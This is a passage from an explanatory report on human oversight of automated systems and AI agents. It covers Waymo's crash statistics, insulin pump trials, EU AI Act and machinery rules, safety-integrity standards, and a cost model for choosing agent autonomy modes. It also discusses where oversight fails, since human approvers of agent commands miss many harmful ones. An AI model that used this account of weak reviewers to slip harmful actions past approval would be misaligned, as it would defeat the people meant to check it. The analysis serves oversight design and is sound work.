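With only 14 crashes, Waymo's true rate could be anywhere from about 8 to 24 per million miles, so its apparent lead over supervised cars is very weak evidence that it was safer. Cruise's rate was higher than the supervised rate by too much to be chance. But the supervised row combines cars from four companies, some with immature software, so we can't tell from it whether Cruise's own cars did better with someone behind the wheel. The two driverless companies' rates differed by a factor of four, which suggests that whose system a car uses is a better guide to its safety than whether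 it is driverless.

Crash reports also leave out the safety driver's successes, because there is no crash to report when the driver takes over in time. In 26 of the 145 supervised crashes, the driver had switched the automation off just before impact, but taking over came too late or didn't help. California collects reports of takeovers, but Chen and Shladover say the state defines them too loosely for companies to report them consistently.

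Companies running driverless cars also had to report even minor contact, whereas some Uber drivers probably didn't report small scrapes. On the other hand, the driverless cars did more of their driving at night, when there was less traffic. Chen and Shladover concluded that there was too little data to say whether the automated cars were safer than human drivers.

Even a larger sample would have selection bias. California permits testing with a safety driver first, then testing without one, then commercial service. Companies therefore remove the driver when and where a system already appears to work well, so driverless cars could have a better record than supervised ones even if removing the driver made every car perform slightly worse.

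### Waymo's crash record

Far more data now exists on how driverless cars compare with ordinary human drivers. Through June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, about a third of them in Phoenix and most of the rest in the San Francisco area and Los Angeles. Its cars were in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Crashes with a serious injury or a death were 95% less common, though the published figures imply only about three such crashes, compared with 58 expected from human drivers.

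The reduction varies a lot by crash type. The 95% intervals below are calculated from the number of Waymo crashes, with the human figure taken as exact.

| Crashes with a reported injury | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| One vehicle into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |
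| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% | 90–100% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |

Waymo's cars have about half as many rear-end crashes per mile as human drivers. These crashes still make up almost half of Waymo's total, compared with about a sixth of the human total, because Waymo's rates for other types of crash are even further below human rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types in federal reports from all the companies that file them, but it uses no mileage, so it can't show whether a larger share means a higher rate.

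More miles have also made the estimates more precise. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, which covers the first 56.7 million miles, found 91% fewer intersection crashes in which an airbag went off, with an interval from 76% to 98%. The counts through June 2026 (12 such crashes against an expected 241) show a 95% reduction, with an interval of roughly 91% to 97%. Waymo still has too few miles to report fatal crashes as a separate category.

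Outside researchers got a similar answer from federal reports, which matters because Waymo has an interest in these numbers. In *Rise of the machines* (2026), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by car insurers, narrowed 1,692 records from 2021 to 2024 to 736 real crashes on public roads with the automation on. They then read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. Only 22% met that standard, since many of the others were scrapes.

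After exclusions, the researchers counted 64 driverless Waymo crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.3 per million. Human drivers had 900,509 police-reported crashes in about 222 billion miles, or 4.1 per million, according to Collision Repair Mag. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of roughly 60% to 76% based on its 64 crashes. Deciding which crashes to count was subjective, though two of the three researchers had to agree on each case.

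Teoh and colleagues also found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they did human-driven cars. In most of the remaining rear-end crashes, therefore, another driver probably hit the Waymo car.

*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports that, in addition to the driverless crashes, Waymo had 25 police-reportable crashes with a person supervising the automation. But Waymo publishes only its driverless miles, so nobody outside the company can calculate the crash rate for supervised cars. It would be about twice the driverless rate if those cars drove 10 million miles, and about half if they drove 40 million.

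### Streets, benchmarks and remote help

The result depends heavily on which human drivers Waymo is compared with. Waymo's cars had slightly more injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco (0.67) than in Phoenix (0.56). But human drivers had 6.71 in San Francisco and only 1.95 in Phoenix, so Waymo's rate was 90% below the human rate in San Francisco and 71% below it in Phoenix.

The two studies disagree widely about San Francisco, where Teoh and colleagues found only a 35% reduction. They counted all police-reportable crashes, not just those with injuries, and compared Waymo's taxis with human drivers across the whole urban area. Waymo's study gives more weight to human crashes in the neighbourhoods where its taxis drive most, which tend to be dense and more dangerous. This adjustment is reasonable, because a taxi in the city centre shouldn't be compared with a commuter on a quiet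 suburban street.

The gap is even wider in Austin, where Waymo reports 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, while IIHS found a crash rate 4% higher than that of human drivers. But the IIHS figure is based on only about 555,000 miles, compared with 21 million for Waymo's. Human drivers would average about two crashes over 555,000 miles, so one crash more or fewer would have greatly changed the IIHS result.

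Waymo raises the injury rate for human drivers to account for the estimated 32% of crashes that are never reported to the police. This adjustment slightly favors its cars. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles instead of 3.77, and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%.

Other differences are harder to adjust for. The human figures include drunk, tired and distracted drivers, which makes them the right benchmark for judging whether the taxis make a city safer. Sober, attentive drivers would be a harder test, but nobody has good mileage figures for them. Human drivers also use older cars. Waymo cites a study done with the insurer Swiss Re that found 92% fewer injury claims for its taxis than for all human-driven cars and 90% fewer than for recent human-driven models, so newer vehicles explain little of the difference.

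The taxis also travel empty some of the time, so there are fewer people to injure. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes with an airbag deployment also fell by 82%. Neither side of the comparison includes driving in snow, because these cities get hardly any, and Waymo can't adjust for time of day. None of these problems seems big enough to cancel out a reduction this large, but they limit the result to these cars on surface streets in these cities.

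Waymo's cars still rely on people after the driver is removed. When a car meets something unusual, it can contact a remote helper for more information about the scene. Waymo says this help is part of the reason it has been able to expand safely. Its crash rates therefore reflect the performance of the cars and their remote helpers together, and the published crash data don't show how often the helpers prevented a problem. Federal reports make the helpers' role even harder to study, because one category covers both people who advise a car and people who drive it remotely. Waymo staff also decide where the cars may drive and whether each new version of the software is ready.

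For other equipment, the closest equivalent is an agent that works alone within set limits and asks for help when unsure. The driving data are good evidence that this arrangement can beat ordinary human control of the same task, but much weaker evidence on whether it beats the same software with an attentive supervisor.

### Insulin pumps and mealtimes

Insulin trials come closer to isolating the effect of the human step, because researchers can randomly assign patients to either mode. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they must take it as a drug. Taking too little damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over the years, and taking too much can lower glucose enough to cause a seizure or loss of consciousness.

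Many patients now use a hybrid system that makes small insulin corrections autonomously but keeps a human in the loop for the largest doses. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, and a controller automatically adjusts the pump's background dose. Before a meal, the patient estimates the meal's carbohydrate content, and the pump calculates a larger dose for the patient to confirm.

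Mealtimes are difficult to automate because food usually raises glucose faster than injected insulin can lower it. A controller that waits for the sensor to show the rise acts late. If it gives a large dose to compensate, much of that insulin may still be working after the meal's effect has passed, and glucose can drop too far.

Petrovski and colleagues (2023) tested how much the precision of the patient's carbohydrate estimate matters. They gave 34 adolescents the same type of pump and randomly assigned them either to count carbohydrates precisely or to choose from three preset meal sizes. Over 12 weeks, those who counted had glucose levels in the target range 80.3% of the time, compared with 73.5% for the others, a difference of about an hour and 40 minutes a day. Time spent at dangerously low glucose levels (below 54 milligrams per decilitre) did not differ significantly. Both groups still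 had to tell the pump about each meal, so neither used it fully autonomously.

A larger trial, *Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes* (2022), seems to point the other way. For each meal, users entered only whether it was the usual size, larger or smaller, and the device calculated every dose. The trial followed 326 children and adults for 13 weeks. HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over two to three months, fell from 7.9% to 7.3% with the device and stayed at 7.7% in the comparison group. Time with glucose below 54 mg/dL was again about the same. Severe lows were more frequent with the device, at 17.7 per 100 patient-years against 10.8, but there were so few that the difference could easily be due to chance.

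The two results are consistent because the studies made different comparisons. In the larger trial, the device did better than a comparison group whose patients kept the treatment they already used, which ranged from injections to partly automated pumps. Petrovski and colleagues kept the pump the same and changed only how patients described their meals, and more careful input from patients gave better blood sugar control.

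Tsoukas and colleagues (2021) tested two systems in 24 adults: a hybrid one that relied on patients to report meals, and an automatic one that received no information about meals. Patients spent about 78% of the time in the target glucose range with the hybrid system and 74% with the automatic one. But the automatic system also delivered pramlintide, a second drug that slows digestion, to compensate for not being told about meals, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the drug from the effect of leaving the patient out.

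A patient knows that a meal is coming before any glucose sensor can detect its effect. Google's operators spent much of their effort entering settings that the software had already chosen, so their step is easier to remove than the patient's.

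## What do laws and safety standards require?

From December 2027 at the earliest, EU law will require that people can monitor, override and stop the AI systems it classes as high-risk. It does not require a person to approve each command that an AI agent sends to a machine. Safety standards for industrial equipment require the parts that protect people to keep working when the ordinary controls, which would include an agent, go wrong.

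Authorities can enforce laws such as the EU's AI Act and Machinery Regulation. Technical standards, such as IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 on safety systems and ISO 10218 on robots, are voluntary in themselves. But if the EU's Official Journal lists a standard, authorities presume that a product built to it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, is non-binding advice.

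| Rule | Force | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | EU law | Applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |
| Machinery Regulation | EU law | Applies from 20 January 2027; the 2006 Machinery Directive applies until then |
| AI requirements for machinery | EU law, still to be written | Must apply by 2 August 2028 |
| Product Liability Directive | EU law, through national laws | Covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 |
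| IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 | Voluntary standards | Second editions, from 2010 and 2016 |
| ISO 10218 | Voluntary standard | New edition since February 2025 |
| CISA's guidance | Advice | No revision since 3 December 2025 |

### The oversight duty in the AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official online text of the AI Act's rule on human oversight, puts the main duty on the provider, the company that develops a high-risk system or sells it under its own name. The people who oversee the system must be able to:

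- understand its abilities and limits, and watch for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it in a way that leaves it in a safe state.

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, human oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The article does not list approval of each action among those measures. It requires advance confirmation only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera, where two competent people must normally verify a match before anyone acts on it. Legislators did not write a similar rule for physical equipment.

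An agent under full execution could therefore comply if an observer understands what it is doing and can stop it safely. Having a human in the loop may not be enough to comply, for example if the approver can't read the code they are approving. The safe stop may be the hardest requirement to meet for physical equipment, because a button that only halts the agent could leave a furnace at 900 °C or an arm holding a flask of acid above someone's hands.

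The item on automation bias is weak because it requires only that people can remain aware of the problem. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis by Laux and Ruschemeier, argues that the Act focuses on providers and so doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. An employer who sends a technician 200 prompts a shift, for example, creates a context that causes it. Article 26 will require the deployer, the organisation using the system, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. But the Act sets no minimum detection rate, so nobody would automatically be in breach if an approver missed most bad commands.

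A weaker duty already applies under Article 4, which requires providers and deployers to support AI literacy among the staff who work with their systems. The 2026 amendments clarify that providers and deployers need not guarantee any particular level of literacy.

### Which equipment counts as high-risk, and when

The AI Act covers physical equipment by two routes. First, Annex III lists sensitive uses, including safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Second, the Act covers products under existing EU safety laws, such as lifts, pressure equipment and medical devices, if the AI is the product or a safety component of it and an outside body must assess the product. The automated controller of an insulin pump could qualify by the second route.

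The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for both groups. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the Annex III rules would have applied. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027, and the rules for products apply from 2 August 2028. Legislators said they postponed the duties because of delays with technical standards and national authorities.

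Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly. If one unit is sold before the deadline, later units of the same type and model are also exempt. It isn't clear what counts as a significant change for an agent. If a supplier replaces the underlying language model in 2029 but keeps the same tools and screens, the system could behave very differently while its documented design looks almost the same.

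The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of "safety component". It no longer covers AI used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, automation or user assistance, but it does cover AI whose failure would endanger health and safety, whatever its purpose.

Suppose an agent chooses the temperature of a pressurised reactor to raise its yield. The agent's purpose is optimisation, but a bad choice could burst the vessel, which suggests that the agent is a safety component. Its status is less clear if a mechanical relief valve would prevent the burst, because the new text doesn't specify whether to judge the agent's failure with or without the valve. If regulators take the valve into account, good independent protection would also reduce the legal requirements that apply to the agent.

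Research laboratories may fall outside the Act because it exempts AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. An agent that a beamline team builds for its own experiments could qualify, but it isn't settled how far the exemption applies when the underlying model is a general commercial product. A factory that buys the same agent to run production can't rely on the exemption.

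### The Machinery Regulation

Article 14 will not apply directly to robot arms because they are machinery, which the Omnibus moved to a part of the AI Act where only a few provisions apply. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from KAN, the German commission for occupational safety standards, notes that this change came at short notice and was contentious for a long time. The European Commission must instead add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation. These must reflect the AI Act's technical rules, including Article 14, and apply by 2 August 2028.

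The list of provisions to carry over omits Article 26, which requires deployers to choose competent overseers. A manufacturer may therefore have to build a robot arm that people can oversee, while the employer's duty to put a capable person in charge comes from workplace safety law.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, applies from 20 January 2027. Manufacturers of most machines, including ordinary industrial robots, can assess their own products and declare them compliant. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories that an outside body must assess. These include safety components that use machine learning and whose behaviour is at least partly "self-evolving", and machines with such systems built in.

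Software falls into these categories only if it performs a safety function. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French body that follows occupational risks in Europe, gives a vision system that detects people as an example of AI that affects safety. If that system uses self-evolving machine learning to stop a robot arm, an outside body must test the design, test an individual unit, or approve the manufacturer's quality system. A language model that only selects which plate the arm picks up next doesn't need this assessment.

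The meaning of "self-evolving" is less certain. A narrow reading covers only software that keeps learning after installation. A wider one includes any neural network whose behaviour came from training, even if nobody changes it afterwards. Only the wider reading would cover a camera system that learned to recognise people before it left the factory and stopped learning then. A language-model agent is harder to classify, because its model may stay fixed while the notes it keeps between runs change what it does.

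The Regulation also requires autonomous machines with self-evolving behaviour to stay within a defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at any time. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in ways that could create a hazard. These requirements resemble campaign approval more than approval of each command.

The Next Web suggests that a Model Hardware Standard file limiting a robot arm's speed and angles may be a regulated safety component, though this is a journalist's inference, not a ruling. Even if it is correct, the file alone wouldn't need an outside assessment, because a list of fixed limits isn't self-evolving. But whoever supplies the file as protection for people could take on a manufacturer's duties, which is a good reason not to rely on it for that purpose.

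### Advice on AI in industrial control

Operational technology is the equipment and software that monitor or control physical processes, such as the opening and closing of valves in a water plant. On 3 December 2025, CISA and eight other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance on it.

They advise that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, because AI may not be reliable enough for critical decisions and can invent plausible but false information. They don't rule out language models for other work. In their overview of industrial networks, predictive machine learning typically runs near the equipment, while language models typically run on business systems, using data exported from the plant. An agent that commands an arm directly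 is much closer to the equipment than those language models are.

The agencies recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because of safety concerns and delays. They warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. Safety thresholds or readings from a separate sensor should trigger human intervention where AI changes the control logic. The agencies also want a way to return to conventional automation or manual control if the AI fails.

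For analysis, they prefer systems that push data out of the plant's network without giving the AI permanent access to it. This is a strict form of analysis-only mode because the AI has no route into the network.

The word "limit" in the guidance doesn't mean "prohibit". The agencies also leave operators to decide how many approvals one person can handle and what counts as a human in the loop for a script with hundreds of commands.

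Later advice is mostly about ordinary computer systems. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), which CISA and four other agencies co-authored in May, recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it also calls for human approval for actions where mistakes could have serious consequences, such as system resets. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) describes ten voluntary practices for handling incidents that US agencies published in October. None of these documents replaces the 2025 guidance.

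### Safety functions and failure rates

The agencies' warning is consistent with a much older engineering principle. IEC 61508 is a general standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511 applies its approach to process plants. Both cover safety functions, which bring equipment to a safe state or keep it there. For example, cutting the power to an overheating reactor is a safety function, while holding the reactor at 80 °C is ordinary control.

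IEC 61511 requires the safety system to be separate enough from the ordinary controls that a fault in those controls can't compromise it, unless they are also built to the safety standard. Building them to that standard is rarely practical. An agent that chooses setpoints belongs with the ordinary controls.

The standards rate each safety function by how rarely it fails. There are four safety integrity levels (SILs):

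| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour, for functions in frequent or constant use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ |

For a function that is rarely needed, the calculation is simple:

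accidents per year = dangerous situations per year × chance that the function fails.

Suppose an agent sends one command a year that would burst a reactor. A SIL 2 shutdown system that fails once in 200 times would allow one accident every 200 years on average. If the only protection were a reviewer who missed 24% of bad requests, as the best group did in the experiments on AI agents described earlier, there would be an accident about every four years. That miss rate is too high even for SIL 1. Those experiments involved office and programming tasks, but they give no reason to count approval as a safety function.

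Testing alone can't show that an agent is good enough for the job either. By the 3/*n* rule from the section on sandboxes, showing fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours would take three million failure-free hours, or more than 340 years on one machine. Engineers also rely on known component failure rates and strict control of the design process, but neither is available for a language model whose supplier can replace it every few months.

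### What ISO 10218 requires of robots

ISO published the current edition of its main standard for industrial robots in February 2025. Part 1 is for robot manufacturers, and Part 2 is for integrators, who turn a robot into a working installation by adding a gripper and sensors and setting it up for a task.

The 2025 edition specifies which safety functions a robot needs and how reliable they must be, while the 2011 edition left more to interpretation. It adds cybersecurity requirements where an attack could affect safety, and includes rules for robots working beside people that were previously in a separate specification. It also refers to "collaborative applications" instead of "collaborative robots", because a robot arm that is otherwise safe around people becomes dangerous when it holds a needle.

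People can work near a moving arm if the installation limits the force of any contact or keeps the arm far enough away to stop in time. For the second method, the minimum distance is roughly

distance = person's movement + arm's movement before braking + arm's braking distance,

plus a margin for sensor errors and outstretched hands. Suppose a person walks towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second while the arm approaches at 0.5. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react and the arm then brakes steadily for 0.3 seconds. The person covers 0.64 metres in that time, and the arm covers 0.05 metres before braking and 0.075 while braking. They need about 0.77 metres between them, plus the margin.

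If a language model made the decision to stop and took 5 seconds, the distance would grow to about 11 metres.

A manufacturer that follows the new edition must still check whether the EU lists that edition under the law that applies to its product. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) changed the list for the old Machinery Directive as late as September.

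### An agent with a robot arm beside people

Suppose a laboratory connects an agent to an arm that moves sample plates while technicians work at the same bench. The standards suggest this division of work:

| Function | Who or what performs it |
|---|---|
| Choosing the plate, the order and the route | The agent |
| Choosing a speed | The agent, up to a cap set by the safety controller |
| Detecting people, limiting force and stopping the arm | The safety controller, independently of the agent |
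| Changing the safety limits | An authorised person |
| Resetting an emergency stop | A person who has checked the area |

The agent can also send the arm a stop request, as long as nobody's safety depends on it. Even after a technician approves a safe movement, the arm has to detect people itself, because a colleague may reach across the bench a minute later.

The integrator assesses the risks of particular tasks, but an agent's main advantage is that it can take on new ones. If the agent picks up a glass pipette that the assessment didn't cover, force limits set for a plastic plate may not protect people nearby. The agent therefore needs a list of approved tools and objects as well as a speed limit, and someone has to reassess the installation before adding to the list.

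Someone who connects an agent to a machine can also become its manufacturer under the Machinery Regulation. This happens if they make a physical or digital change that the original manufacturer didn't plan for, and the change creates a new hazard or increases a risk enough to require certain new protective measures. Connecting an agent probably doesn't meet this test if the agent works entirely within the arm's existing safety limits, but it might if the agent controls those limits.

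### Who answers for an approved command?

Suppose the agent proposes a fast movement, a technician approves it, and the robot arm breaks a colleague's wrist. No EU law makes the technician automatically responsible or treats the approval as a complete defence for everyone else. Several parties could be liable at once.

If the arm should have detected the colleague and didn't, the manufacturer or integrator may be liable for a defective product. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. Under the Directive, an injured person doesn't have to prove negligence. A mistake by a third party, such as the technician, doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim, although national law may let the manufacturer recover some of the money from others.

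The employer may be responsible if it switched off a sensor, skipped the risk assessment or assigned approvals to an untrained person. EU workplace law makes employers responsible for their workers' safety, and the workers' own duties don't remove that responsibility. In some countries, an injured worker would claim from an accident insurance scheme instead of suing the employer. The United States has no federal equivalent of the EU's Machinery Regulation, but employers there must keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards.

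The technician could also face consequences, especially for approving the movement while the colleague's hand was in plain view. In the Tempe crash described earlier, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was an observer in a car, and the case doesn't bind courts elsewhere, but it shows that the person nearest the controls can be blamed even when investigators also criticise the company.

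The legal position of the model's developer is the least settled. If the laboratory itself connected a general-purpose model to an arm over the internet, a court would have to decide whether the model was a defective component or a tool that the laboratory misused. The misuse argument may be weaker if the developer promotes the model for operating hardware. A separate EU law on AI liability won't settle the matter soon, because the Commission withdrew its proposal for one in 2025.

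CISA and its partners write that "ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety", but that doesn't specify which humans. Responsibility after an accident will depend largely on what the approver could see and had time to check. The agencies recommend logging the AI's actions under an identity distinct from any human user's. For an approved command, the log should also keep the exact prompt the approver saw, because a record of only the click on "approve" makes the approver look responsible for details the screen may not have shown.

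## How should an operator choose a mode and change it?

An operator can give one agent different modes for different tasks. The agent might move an empty stage without asking, run a night of measurements under campaign approval, and need a person's consent before it heats the only sample of a protein. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the software that surrounds language models, treats autonomy as a setting that operators can adjust for each task and tool. Researchers disagree about how much autonomy that setting should allow.

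### Three positions on autonomy

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks systems by how much the model controls. At the second-highest level, people decide which functions exist, and the system decides which to use, when and how. At the highest level, the system writes and runs its own code beyond limits that people set in advance. Mitchell and colleagues oppose building systems at the highest level but accept agents over which people keep some control.

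Mitchell and colleagues looked at how autonomy affects 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. They concluded that risks to people grow as people give up control, and they found no clear benefit from full autonomy to weigh against those risks. Actions that are safe separately can combine into something harmful. Guardrails cover only what their designers thought of, while an agent that writes code can keep creating processes outside them. They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and people found the error by comparing separate warning systems.

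This is a review of products and earlier research, with no accident rates, so it is better evidence for the direction of the risk than for its size. The missile case also depended on having independent warning systems to compare as well as a person present. The definition leaves a lot of room for autonomy below the top level. An agent that can only call a reviewed set of tools stays below that level even if it works all night without approval. QuEra's laser agent is harder to place because it wrote and ran its own programs, but on a test set-up and within a scope engineers had chosen.

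Researchers who favour autonomy within approved limits want people to decide in advance where an agent may act, instead of approving each step. Liu and colleagues, who ran the Toronto campaign, argue that this saves human attention for exceptional decisions. Du and colleagues would let agents handle routine calibration, measurement and first analyses, while scientists choose the goal, interpret the results and keep control of any consequential or irreversible action. At the Advanced Photon Source accelerator, for example, an agent measures the beam's emittance, which describes how tightly its electrons are packed. The agent picks the configuration, and an existing, tested routine scans the magnets.

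This position is weakest where nobody can write down the dangerous conditions in advance, as with a new reaction.

Developers of self-driving laboratories are more likely to see the routine human step as the problem. Volk and Abolhasani (2024), in *Performance metrics to unleash the power of self-driving labs*, point out that methods such as reinforcement learning need more data than a laboratory can usually produce if a person carries results and settings between the software and the equipment. One of their reactors could take up to 1,200 measurements an hour. They report its running time as two days without help and up to a month if someone made fresh batches of an ingredient that spoiled after two days.

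Volk and Abolhasani recommend human transfer for expensive experiments and for equipment that breaks down often, because a person can filter out bad settings and fix faults as they occur.

Hur and Lee (2026) go further in *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck*. They argue that the agent itself must decide whether a proposed experiment is feasible and worth doing, a judgment that a person still makes in most self-driving laboratories. They propose a system to do this but report no results. They also cite Gupta and colleagues, who found in 2025 that some language-model agents chose the same experiments even after the researchers had shuffled the results the agents were supposed to learn from. Hur and Lee therefore plan to pass results through a statistical model instead of relying on the language model alone.

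In *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions*, Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues (2026) criticize many self-driving laboratories for assuming nearly perfect automation, when in practice robots drop vials and start with parts missing. They built a remote control system that lets a person use a 3D mouse to steer the robot arm through such faults. The A-Lab already depends on people in this way. When a rack jams at night, work stops. A graduate student gets an alert and can try to fix the problem from bed, according to Scientific American.

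### Facts and acceptable risk

Experiments could settle some of this disagreement. How much time approval takes depends on what one approval covers. An OpenAI agent connected to the laboratory of the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks ran more than 36,000 different reactions and cut the cost of producing a protein by 40% compared with a published benchmark. If a person had spent 10 seconds approving each reaction, approval would have taken 100 hours. But Ginkgo's system handles plates of 384 samples, so a person could have approved about 94 plates instead. At five minutes a plate, that would have taken less than eight hours.

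Whether the agent chooses well enough to work without a scientist is also a factual question. The A-Lab's 2023 paper reported that the lab had autonomously made dozens of new materials in a matter of days. The team later had to correct the paper after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. A laboratory that ruins its own $200 sample bears the loss but also benefits from working faster, while a technician who gets burned may not benefit at all. Mitchell and colleagues want people always to be able to say no, and better average results from the agent wouldn't meet that demand. A developer who accepts one lost plate a month for ten times the data isn't making a factual mistake either, as long as only plates are at stake.

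### What to ask about each action

Reversibility and severity come first. They are separate questions, because spilling a cheap buffer solution is irreversible and hardly matters.

The same mistake can cost a hundred times as much if it goes undetected for longer. Suppose a pipetting robot prepares 20 samples an hour, each worth $100, and the agent sets the wrong volume. A scale that detects the error after 10 minutes limits the loss to about three samples, or $300. If nobody notices until the next morning, 14 hours later, the robot will have spoiled 280 samples worth $28,000.

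Speed can rule out approval of individual commands altogether, whatever the other factors suggest.

The last two factors are the agent's error rate and the reviewer's detection rate. Operators need to know both for the specific action, because an agent may handle motors well but chemistry badly, and a reviewer who knows the sample may catch a wrong temperature but miss a faulty loop in a script.

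| Action | What matters most | Reasonable starting mode |
|---|---|---|
| Move an empty stage within its limits | Cheap, reversible and visible at once | Full execution |
| Measure a plate of finished reactions overnight | The worst likely result is a wasted measurement | Campaign approval |
| Heat the only sample of a protein | Irreversible, and the reviewer may know its melting point | Human-in-the-loop |
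| Correct an electron beam's path | Too fast for a person or a language model | Conventional controller, with limits that a person approves |
| Mix chemicals in a new combination | Severe, and the warning may come too late | Analysis-only, until a chemist has run a small trial |

*Externalization in LLM Agents* describes a common way to combine modes, in which the agent works alone but stops for a person when an action is irreversible or involves sensitive data, or when the agent's confidence is below a threshold. The first two triggers can be fixed rules, but the confidence threshold misses mistakes the agent is confident about.

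### Expected value per action

These factors can go into a simple calculation. Let

- *p* be the chance that a proposed command is harmful
- *V* the value of a good command
- *H* the cost of a harmful one
- *d* the reviewer's detection rate
- *f* the share of good commands that the reviewer wrongly rejects
- *c* the cost of one review, including delay.

The average value of one action is then

full execution = (1 − *p*)*V* − *pH*

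approval = (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)*V* − *p*(1 − *d*)*H* − *c*

analysis-only = 0.

The zero assumes that nobody carries out the action. If a technician would do it by hand instead, the operator should replace the zero with the value of that work, minus the technician's time and mistakes.

Take an invented example in which 2 commands in 1,000 are harmful (*p* = 0.002), a good command is worth $40, the reviewer wrongly rejects 2% of good commands, and a review costs $5. A harmful command costs $50,000, and the reviewer catches 70% of them. Full execution gives

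0.998 × 40 − 0.002 × 50,000 = 39.92 − 100 ≈ −$60.

Approval gives

0.998 × 0.98 × 40 − 0.002 × 0.3 × 50,000 − 5 = 39.12 − 30 − 5 ≈ $4.

Changing the detection rate or the cost of harm changes the best mode:

| Cost of harm | Detection rate | Full execution | Approval | Analysis-only | Best mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 70% | −$60 | $4 | $0 | Approval |
| $50,000 | 5% | −$60 | −$61 | $0 | Analysis-only |
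| $2,000 | 70% | $36 | $33 | $0 | Full execution |

In the second row, approval is slightly worse than having no reviewer because the reviewer catches too few commands to justify the reviews. The 5% detection rate is about what Anthropic measured among software testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts.

In the third row, technical limits cut the possible damage from $50,000 to $2,000, which raises the best available value from $4 to $36. An interlock that costs $10,000 would therefore pay for itself after about 315 actions. A better reviewer would help less. With the cost of harm still at $50,000, raising the detection rate from 70% to 90% would raise the value of approval from $4 to $24.

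Subtracting the first formula from the second shows when approval beats full execution:

*pdH* > *c* + (1 − *p*)*fV*

The left side is the harm that the reviewer prevents, and the right side is the cost of review in time and rejected good commands. With a 70% detection rate, approval is the best mode in this example when a harmful command costs between about $4,100 and $57,000. Below that range, reviews cost more than they save. Above it, the expected harm from commands the reviewer misses outweighs the benefit of the action. The cost of the pipetting error falls below the range if the scale catches it and inside the range if nobody notices until morning, so adding a scale could justify removing the approval step.

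When harm costs $50,000, the reviewer has to catch at least 66% of harmful commands for approval to beat analysis-only. In the experiments on AI agents described earlier, only the better results reached that level.

### When the average misleads

An average of $4 per action is reassuring only to an operator who can survive a large loss. In the first row of the table, a harmful command gets past the reviewer about once in 1,667 actions, so over 1,000 actions there is a 45% chance of at least one $50,000 loss. A large company can absorb that, but a small laboratory with one detector and no money for another might have to close.

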